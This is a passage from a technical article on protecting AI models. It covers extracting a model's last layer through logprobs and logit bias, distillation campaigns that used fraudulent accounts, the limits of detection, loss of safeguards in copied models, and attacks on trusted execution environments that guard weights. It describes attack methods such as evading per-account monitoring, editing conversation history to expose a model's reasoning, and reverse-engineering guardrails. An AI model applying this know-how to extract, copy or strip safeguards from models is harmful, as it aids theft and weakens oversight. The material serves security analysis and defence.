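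The computation required grows even faster, with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. They extrapolate that the attack would take thousands of years on a 70-billion-weight model, though they warn that this figure is only meant to give an intuition. The attacker would gain only a more precise estimate of the same single layer.

### Two settings that exposed the layer

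None of the providers showed customers all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number from -100 to 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for instance to ban a word.

The two settings together revealed far more than either did alone, because a customer could use the bias to lift any token into the top five and then read its logprob. Each logprob differs from the token's logit by an unknown amount, but this amount is the same for every token in one reply, so subtracting one token's logprob from another's cancels it. The differences still depend linearly on $h$, so the rank argument works for them too.

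A content guardrail would not have blocked the prompts, since each could be a single harmless token. The number of queries was more noticeable. Finding ada's width took up to two million queries, and finding those of the GPT-3.5 models took up to 40 million each. At 1,000 queries a minute, those totals would take about a day and a half for ada and four weeks for a GPT-3.5 model.

The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined logprobs with logit bias. Anthropic's interface had never offered logit bias, so it was not vulnerable.

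These changes made the attack more expensive but still possible. A customer who sees only the chosen token can still learn about the logits by finding how much bias it takes to change the choice. The best such method in Carlini's paper needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when logprobs are available. The group estimated that the attack would cost about ten times as much overall, which would raise the cost of recovering ada's last layer from $4 to $40 and those of the GPT-3.5 models to between $20,000 and $80,000. Finlayson's 2024 estimate for an older method was a factor of 32. These prices would deter a student but not a large company, though the company would have little use for one layer.

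Around the same time, OpenAI began to show more logprobs. A user in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that the limit had risen from five to 20 and that biases no longer changed which tokens appeared. The danger had come from letting customers choose which scores to see. The visible scores cannot determine the layer by themselves, because each new prompt to a model with a width of 4,096 adds 4,096 unknown numbers in $h$ but at most 20 visible scores, so more prompts only widen the gap.

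Some of those customers had good reasons to choose which tokens' probabilities they saw. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer described using biases so that the list of top logprobs would contain only the tokens of interest. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another wanted to sort headlines into categories such as art and sports, with a probability for each. The restricted interface reports no probability for a category outside the top 20. Logit bias still works for steering text, and OpenAI still documents it with the same range.

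Carlini and colleagues considered stricter defences, each with its own drawback:

- Removing logit bias would stop the attack but also take away a tool that developers use to control output. A list of banned tokens would preserve some of that control.
- Random noise in the logits would hide the pattern, but enough of it could make the model less useful.
- A limit on biased queries per prompt would require the provider to track every user's queries, and attackers could spread theirs over several accounts.
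- Extra random dimensions in the last layer would make the model look wider than it is. In a demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024.

An organisation that hosts its own private model must also decide whether to expose logprobs and logit bias. Its gateway can remove either parameter from requests before they reach the serving engine, and probably should for any application that does not need it.

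### What the numbers still reveal

Accounts of how many interfaces still return logprobs conflict. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did so, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it reports a direct count of services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 reachable services, 164 (23%) returned between five and 20 logprobs, including all of xAI's models there and several from OpenAI.

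Chauvin's group used logprobs for a legitimate purpose, detecting when a provider changes a model without telling its customers. They send a one-letter prompt every hour and test whether the average logprobs have shifted. In experiments on open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. It would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while two methods that rely on text alone would cost $146 and $332. Over more than four months, the group monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed the details, so some could be false alarms. The method doesn't need logit bias, so a provider can allow it without making the 2024 attack possible again.

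Even a short list of logprobs can reveal how a provider runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of the logits from a single reply, because each format can represent only certain values. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The format gives a competitor no information about the model's weights.

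Logits can also reveal what was in the prompt. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open models and asked whether a certain object was present, with a one-word answer. They trained simple classifiers on the top logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur. Longer lists of logits also revealed the object's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and to some extent what else was in the picture. This is harmless if the person who reads the logits also supplied the image. It would matter if a hospital sent an outside partner yes-or-no answers about patients' scans along with the logits.

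An interface that accepts biases can still leak information about the model even when it hides the logprobs. In October 2026, Chen and Gong recovered information that even a complete list of probabilities would not contain, as described in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*. In exact arithmetic, an equal shift in all the logits is undetectable. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so such a shift can change which token is chosen after a bias is added. Using only the chosen tokens, Chen and Gong recovered the last layer of a small model, again up to an unknown linear transformation. They also recovered original logits for all 128 test inputs on each of three open-source serving engines, including vLLM.

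Their method assumes that the engine always picks the highest-scoring token and that identical queries produce identical scores. A busy commercial service may not meet the second condition, since other requests in the batch can alter the rounding. The proposed fix, which needs little computation, is for the engine to subtract the largest logit from all of them before it adds the customer's bias. In their tests this removed every trace of the shift and did not change the chosen tokens. Customers can still use biases to find the differences between logits.

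### What an interface can hide

An interface that returns only text and accepts no biases prevents every method described here from recovering the model's width or last layer, but it hides much less about how the model behaves. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such an interface.

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) makes this precise for interfaces that show the probabilities of the top $K$ tokens. Many different models could have produced the same list. For one prompt, the greatest possible disagreement between any two of them about the probability of any group of tokens is

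$$1-\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}p_i,$$

the total probability of the tokens that the interface leaves out. If the 20 visible tokens account for 98% of the probability, the hidden part can change the model's behaviour at that step by at most two percentage points.

If the model chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities, removing the numbers only slows the observer down, because repeating a prompt reveals roughly how probable the likely tokens are. A token with a probability of 30% will appear about 300 times in 1,000 repetitions, give or take 15, while a token with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear. The rank calculation needs accurate scores for thousands of such unlikely tokens, whereas someone who wants to imitate the model mainly needs the likely ones. A provider can therefore withhold the information that exposes the weights with little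 effect on most users, but it cannot withhold the likely answers, which customers pay for and a rival could use to train a copy.

Refusals also reveal information about a system's guardrails. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the guardrail decisions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from outside, with a rule matching rate above 0.92 and for less than $85 in API fees. However, an outside tester sees only the final text, so a refusal by a separate guardrail can look the same as one the model learned in training, and the imitation may combine the two.

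## The distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026

Even with a text-only interface, a rival can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers for this purpose through thousands of false accounts. By September it had accused seven. Most of the detail about these campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has described its evidence without releasing the underlying records.

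### How a model learns from another's answers

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model (the student) to predict each answer one token at a time. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to $L$. Once training has raised that probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. Over many answers the student picks up the habits that make the teacher's tokens likely, such as testing a program before calling it finished. Its weights and architecture can be quite different from the teacher's.

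A record of the teacher's reasoning is more useful for distillation than the final answer alone. A corrected line of code shows the fix, while the reasoning also shows how the model found the fault. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the thinking behind finished answers step by step. It also had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. A company can use such scores to train its own model on Claude's judgement through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training favours those with the highest scores.

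Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method. Developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a licence could allow another company to do the same. Outsiders who distil a model without permission use much the same training method, but they usually get only text, whereas a developer can use its own model's full list of probabilities for every token. Outsiders also pay for the text and break the vendor's terms by training a competing model on it.

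### Sixteen million exchanges

In February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted Claude's strongest skills, which Anthropic lists as coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. Moonshot also collected answers on data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

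Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the labs bought access from resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions. It based them on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against that company's published product plans. The matches to named people are the hardest to explain as coincidence, but outsiders cannot verify them. Linking an account to a lab also does not prove that the lab trained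 on every exchange from that account. Some of the 16 million exchanges could have been ordinary requests from other people on a shared network.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. A detector tuned to the prompts seen in a campaign may therefore be out of date a week later.

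In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the labs' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. None of the three labs had replied to Fox News when the article appeared.

### What a limit per account would miss

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Klein told Fox News that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over 30 days, 670 exchanges are about 22 a day, which a programmer with a coding assistant can easily exceed. But some accounts were used more heavily than others. Moonshot had only hundreds, which must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

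Anthropic later disclosed enough to repeat the calculation for other campaigns. The Alibaba figures below come from Anthropic's June letter to two US senators, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics*. The others come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
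|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |

On these averages, a limit of 100 requests a day would have affected only Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), which could have avoided it by using three times as many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Under the same limit, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send that many requests, which is not far beyond the number a single reseller was already running in February. Rate limits make distillation more expensive, but they don't identify who is doing it.

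### Relayed customers and bought transcripts

In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Its June letter had reported 28.8 million up to 5 June, or 640,000 a day. Even if all of those took place in May or later, the remaining 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Either the campaign grew quickly, or Anthropic later attributed more traffic to it. Anthropic also reported over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot in the same three months and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

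The newer campaigns relied less on invented prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own and saved exchanges for training. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance records. Another request, relayed by DeepSeek, exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

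An organisation's own runtime layer could not have prevented such a leak. If a company allows its gateway to use Kimi, the gateway logs a request to Moonshot and an answer from Moonshot, wherever the answer was computed. Masking card numbers at the gateway would still help by keeping them out of the request.

SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to harvest such conversations. Tom's Hardware points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that this trade is hard to stop because the accounts that produced the transcripts can be legitimate. A company whose staff use Claude through a cheap reseller may be supplying the training data.

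Other American developers describe similar activity. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a 12 February letter to a congressional committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI also described pipelines that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. According to Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

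### The US government's case and China's reply

In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of distillation on an industrial scale. In a memo, he promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted the copied abilities would last as detection improved.

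On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

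The advisory is a second source for the accusations, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the source models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic wrote in the same week that only one distillation case involved Fable, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu.

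China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press for its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Alibaba had also not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published a defence of the company in June.

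*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" now that it has climbed it. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to head a research institute.

Western critics also see a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data.

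Distillation is common, as the critics say, but that doesn't excuse false identities, stolen payment cards or the secret forwarding of customers' data. Thinking Machines needed none of these to use Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The fraud would not prove, however, that Chinese models owe most of their quality to American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which it uses to argue for restricting Chinese labs' access to advanced chips. A lawsuit might have put more of its evidence before a judge, but Anthropic had not announced one when Lichtenberg's article appeared in late February.

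### What the defences cost other customers

Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to resell Claude or operate from an unsupported country. Honest students and researchers have to go through the same checks. Identity checks do little to stop attackers from using keys stolen from legitimate companies, such as the keys the LiteLLM malware collected, because the account owners are genuine.

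Traffic classifiers are difficult to evaluate because a provider rarely knows for certain which customers are distilling. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated the users of an imaginary AI company, so Lee knew the correct label for every session. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, Lee's detector scored 0.993 against the correct labels but 0.313 against the incomplete labels a real security team would have.

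Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its newest classifier, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies per request, a company that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked. It might also have to pay for them. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September to make repeated distillation attempts expensive, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

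Behavioural fingerprints can link accounts that look harmless individually. Khilar tested how well this works when an attacker has disguised payments and internet addresses, leaving only the questions as evidence. The test added 50 accounts to real chatbot conversations. These accounts worked through a training dataset together, each no busier than a typical user. Monitoring accounts one by one caught almost none of these campaigns. Monitoring for groups of accounts with unusually similar shifts in topic caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

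Attackers can hide by mixing in ordinary questions, but every campaign that escaped all of Khilar's detectors improved the student model at most 42% as much as a detectable one did. False alarms are a harder problem, because honest users also act together. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for distillation. It could easily flag a company that was only comparing vendors before a purchase.

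Khilar also gives a limit that no cleverer monitor can overcome. Suppose groups of honest users who behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{detection rate}\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such groups appear in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch at most 5% of campaigns. Relayed requests may be the worst case because they come from real users. If similar groups appear every week, the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate.

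The test was also easier than a real provider's task because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the users in each test. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The method worked much better when other evidence had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, finding 96% to 100% of the campaign, although with thresholds chosen in hindsight. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looks for a different trace, left by the software that distributes the requests among accounts.

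Some of that other evidence could come from rival vendors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, although Anthropic considers antitrust law an obstacle and has asked Congress to make sharing easier. A customer mistakenly added to a shared list could lose access to several vendors at once.

Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of some conversations, which was a common way to get the model to reveal its full reasoning. Developers see less of how the model reached an answer, and some have had to adapt their software. Changing the answers themselves has worked less well so far. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine such defences, and most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation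 Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that whether one defence looked effective depended on what they assumed about the attacker.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to limit distillation without making honest users' answers worse. A model normally makes its random choices independently for each account, so 50 accounts asking similar questions get a variety of answers. The method links those choices across accounts. Each account still gets answers with the usual probabilities, but the 50 answers together contain less new material for training.

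The US agencies recommend a cruder defence, which is to "subtly alter" the answers given to suspected distillers. Of the defences, this could do the most harm to a customer under false suspicion, who could complain about a refusal but may never notice slightly worse answers. The agencies also warn that the Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such changes, so a distiller may notice before an honest customer does.

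In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that its new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. This is Anthropic's own early estimate, and it is based on tokens of Claude's reasoning, so it does not cover ordinary answers, transcripts bought elsewhere or traffic that moved to other vendors. A 99% cut to the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would still leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in the February post. Anthropic also turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

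### Safeguards in a copied model

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a copy has Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In February it said copies were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and in September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. This is clearly true of the classifiers, account bans and logs, which are outside the model. They run on Anthropic's systems, and training on Claude's answers does not copy them. A copier could at most imitate a guardrail from its refusals, as Yao and colleagues did.

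The refusals Claude learned in training appear in its answers, so a student model trained on enough refusals would learn to refuse too. But a lab that wants coding skills mostly asks harmless coding questions, and it has good reason to delete any refusals it gets.

Experiments on other models suggest that safety is easily lost in distillation. In *DART* (2026), a student model learned to reason about when demographic differences matter but did not learn the teacher's unstated limits on harmful output. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a similar failure in medical models trained only on a teacher's safe answers. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that distillation can also damage a student's existing safety training, even when the training tasks are harmless.

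Developers can deliberately pass a teacher's refusals on to a student. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost all requests, including harmless ones, and produced students that learned its safety behaviour but still answered harmless requests. Some traits may also pass to a student unintentionally. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's hidden traits from data on unrelated subjects. It is uncertain whether this would happen between models as different as Claude and Alibaba's Qwen.

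A lab can also add its own safeguards, and DeepSeek's interest in politically acceptable answers suggests it was training some limits into its models. The lab chooses whether those limits cover weapons or hacking. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the lab's filters and try to train the refusals away.

Safeguards on the original model can still limit what a copy learns. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the attempts less productive. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. One vendor's filter therefore protects a skill only as well as the weakest filter on a comparable model. Filtering every model might not be enough either, because Anthropic's experiments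 suggest that distilling general reasoning can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from conversations that barely mention either subject.

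## CloakLM and confidential computing: weights on rented hardware

Distillation produces only an imitation of a model, but someone who copies the weights has the model itself. Many owners run their models on rented GPUs in another company's data centre, where they control the software but not the machines. They can encrypt the weights on disk, but in practice a GPU needs the decrypted weights to compute an answer. Techniques for computing on encrypted weights exist, but they are not yet practical for models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs.

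The serving engine loads the weights once, at start-up. They go from disk to the server's main memory and then to the GPU's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its GPUs. They stay there unchanged until the service stops, so a thief who fails to read them the first time can try again.

### Who could read the weights

The cloud provider runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among several customers' virtual machines. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted hosting, warns that in a conventional deployment the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. An intruder who takes over the provider's systems can read it too.

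Another customer of the same host may also be able to read the weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby ones, to read the weights of a model that another tenant was running on the same GPU. The researchers compared simple statistics of each layer with those of public models and could reliably tell which family a fine-tuned model came from. They left rebuilding a working model to later research. Large models usually fill whole machines, so they rarely share a GPU with another customer's work, but they still share networks. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, warn of other hosts and GPUs in the same data centre that can reach the memory from outside, and of people who attach a device to the PCIe connection. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network exactly from PCIe traffic.

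### How a server earns the decryption key

Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on it. The hardware sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE) that the machine's administrator should not be able to read. The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only after checking what runs inside the TEE. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design the company is exploring with Tinfoil, an open-source project for private AI.

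Suppose a developer wants to run its private model for a bank on a cloud provider's GPUs. The developer encrypts the weights, packs them into a container image and signs it. Anyone may store or copy this image, because it is useless without the key.

The provider then starts a confidential virtual machine. During a measured start-up, the system computes a hash of each piece of software $s_i$ before running it, and combines that hash with the result so far:

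$$r_i=H\big(r_{i-1}\,\|\,H(s_i)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value. Measurement makes an alteration visible but does not stop the altered program from starting.

The next step is attestation. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and requests a signed report from the hardware. This report contains the final hash and the public key. The GPU produces its own report, signed with a key that Nvidia fused into the chip during manufacture.

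The developer's key server verifies the signatures and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If they match, the server encrypts the key that decrypts the weights, using the public key from the report, and sends it back. An impostor who intercepted the genuine report and forwarded it could not decrypt the reply, because only the virtual machine has the matching private key.

The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in protected memory. The processor encrypts this memory with a key unique to that virtual machine, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext.

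The weights must still cross PCIe, which the design treats as untrusted. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys. The virtual machine then re-encrypts the weights and puts them in a buffer that both can access. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, where hardware firewalls block requests from the host.

The bank runs its own check before it sends any prompts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) shows this side of the exchange, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The user's computer compares the server's hash with one the researchers have published, then encrypts each message so that only the protected environment can read it.

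Red Hat's post includes a demonstration video but no security tests or speed measurements, and the company notes that the work is not part of a supported product.

### Approving the software and guarding the key

Attestation verifies which software is running but not whether it is safe. LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 came from the company's own pipeline with a valid signature. If an owner had approved that build for use in a TEE, its hash would have matched and the key server would have released the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that anyone can reproduce exactly, so that each party can compile the public source code and compare the result with the published file. This check would probably have exposed version 1.107.0, which did not match its official source code.

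An attacker can also get the weights through the key server. If it belongs to the owner's cloud account, a thief who takes over an administrator's login can find the encrypted weights in storage and add a rule that permits decryption outside the TEE. Owners can instead run a key server on their own machine, but then they have to build it to check attestation reports correctly. For models that would be most dangerous if stolen, the guide cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that calls for the TEE to generate and store the keys itself.

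Owners also have to withdraw approval from old software. Otherwise an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, receive the key because that version is still approved, and then exploit the flaw. Revocation is easy to forget, as LiteLLM's unrevoked master key showed.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design with much less software to approve. Most of the inference server, including the parts that change often, stays outside the trusted environment and handles only encrypted data. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system after review by several engineers. It comes much closer than a full serving engine to meeting the old requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. However, the build system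 then needs the protection that LiteLLM's lacked.

Anthropic was still in the early stages of this work in June 2025. Not every accelerator fully supported confidential computing, so for the time being the company relied on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings.

### What the protected GPU leaves exposed

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The A100s in Bonn's hospital server are older and do not have it.

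Even on newer GPUs, the weights are plaintext in the GPU's memory. The firewalls control who can read them, but the GPU does not encrypt its memory because decrypting the weights on every pass would be too slow. Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who controls the host, alters traffic on PCIe or removes the GPU, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, consider such probing difficult and very likely to destroy the chip, so the exclusion seems reasonable for most owners.

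Gu's group, from IBM and Ohio State University, also examined the transfers between processor and GPU. They found that one control channel encrypted its messages but not the information used to manage the queue. In their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that Nvidia's system protects bulk data but "not always the context around it". This exposes much less than a leak of the weights would. But much of Nvidia's system is closed, and the researchers had to use patents and intercepted messages to infer how parts of it work, so outsiders can't easily tell what else might leak.

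When a model needs several GPUs, the connections between them must also be protected. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the multi-GPU mode for Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, the fast link between GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, does encrypt it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that Blackwell servers can protect up to eight GPUs together. A model spread over several racks also uses ordinary network links, which this protection does not cover.

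In the same post, Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its own tests of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. Jain's group cite earlier studies that put the extra delay at roughly 10% to 20%, and they conclude that this keeps confidential computing out of many production systems. If Nvidia's figures hold up elsewhere, speed is a weaker reason to avoid confidential computing on new hardware.

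### The memory encryption that repeated itself

In 2025 researchers published two physical attacks on TEEs, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Both place a device between a server's memory modules and its motherboard, and both exploit the way that server processors encrypt main memory. The ciphertext $c$ depends on the key $k$, the address $a$ and the data $m$:

$$c=E_k(a,m).$$

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so writing the same value to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. An observer can see this repetition without decrypting anything, and it may reveal a secret if the secret determines what a program writes or reads.

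An older Intel design for personal computers varied the ciphertext with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB, too little for a large language model. Manufacturers gave up this variation so that the server versions could protect up to 1 TB.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted Intel's attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report claiming that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE. A model owner's key server would accept the report and send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. The group also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. So a thief whose own machine passes attestation may not need to attack the server that runs the model.

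The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for a similar setup. A dishonest technician at a cloud provider might have that access, but someone who breaks in over the internet would not.

AMD and Intel do not plan to fix the problem in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel takes the same position and told Chuang's group that a software update could not change the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

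AMD and Intel warned in advance that their TEEs do not fully withstand physical attacks, but many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust whoever operates the machine. They are still protected from remote intruders and from administrators who never enter the building, but they have to trust the provider's physical security and staff. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist these attacks better. Some services now check that a processor is in a known cloud facility, and others plan to accept only individually approved processors, which would make a key stolen from any other processor useless. An owner that ships its model to customers' own devices cannot use this remedy, because the customer has physical access.

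Guarding the hardware does not prevent attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which extracts a root secret used to derive their attestation keys. A model's owner could have the key server refuse that generation of processors, but some rented machines would then be unusable.

### CloakLM: readable weights in a hidden order

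CloakLM, which appeared in June 2026, needs no special hardware. Jain's group leave the weights in plaintext and hide how they fit together.

Serving software normally stores weights in GPU memory in long unbroken stretches, with the layers in order, so someone who copies the raw memory can see where each layer begins and which one follows. CloakLM rearranges the weights in 2 MB pages, each holding about a million 16-bit weights. The GPU keeps a table that translates the program's addresses into physical locations, so the program still reads the right weights and the model's answers stay the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges stored in one unbroken stretch fell from 91% to 2%.

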